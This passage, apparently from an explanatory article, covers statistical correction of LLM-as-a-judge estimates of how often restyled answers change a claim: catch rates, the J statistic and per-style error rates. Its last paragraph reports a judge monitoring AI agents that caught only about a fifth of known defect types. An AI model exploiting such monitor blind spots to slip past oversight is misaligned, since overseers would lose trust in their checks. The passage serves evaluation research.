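The assumption fails if the planted edits are easier to notice than real changes. The judge then catches a smaller share of real changes than the test suggests, so it misses more changed rewrites than the correction allows for. The table repeats the example with different catch rates, with the judge still flagging 12 percent of all rewrites and clearing 95 percent of faithful ones.

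| Real changes caught | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 30% | 28% |

Kaliutau's results show how large the error could be. DeepSeek caught 84 percent of the edits when they stood alone, but only 22 percent when they were part of wider rewrites. If it flagged 12 percent of a collection of restyled answers and cleared 95 percent of the faithful ones, the estimated share of answers with a changed claim would be 9 percent using the first catch rate and 41 percent using the second. Priest's results are another reason for caution, because the auditors caught nearly all of the planted reversals but seldom flagged the same ordinary rewrites.

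Easy controls cause the opposite error, making the estimate of drift too high. A judge might correctly find no changed claim in 95 percent of texts that only gain a new heading, but in only 90 percent of faithful paraphrases. In the original example, using 90 percent instead of 95 would reduce the estimated drift from 8 to 2.5 percent. The test set should therefore include full rewrites with subtle changes to claims, as well as paraphrases that people have checked for faithfulness.

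Evaluators also shouldn't assume that error rates from one style apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. He summarised each judge's quality as:

> J = share caught + share cleared − 1

The correction divides by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so small errors can change the estimate a lot when the judge is weak. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look less accurate, and the result was misleadingly confident. A judge may also find changes harder to spot in a chatty persona's answers than in plain ones, so a comparison of styles needs separate error rates for each style.

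A judge that flags almost nothing provides little evidence that the rewrites are faithful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and in one set of results it flagged nothing. The correction can't recover a true rate when there are no flags, so people have to read a sample of the cases the judge cleared.
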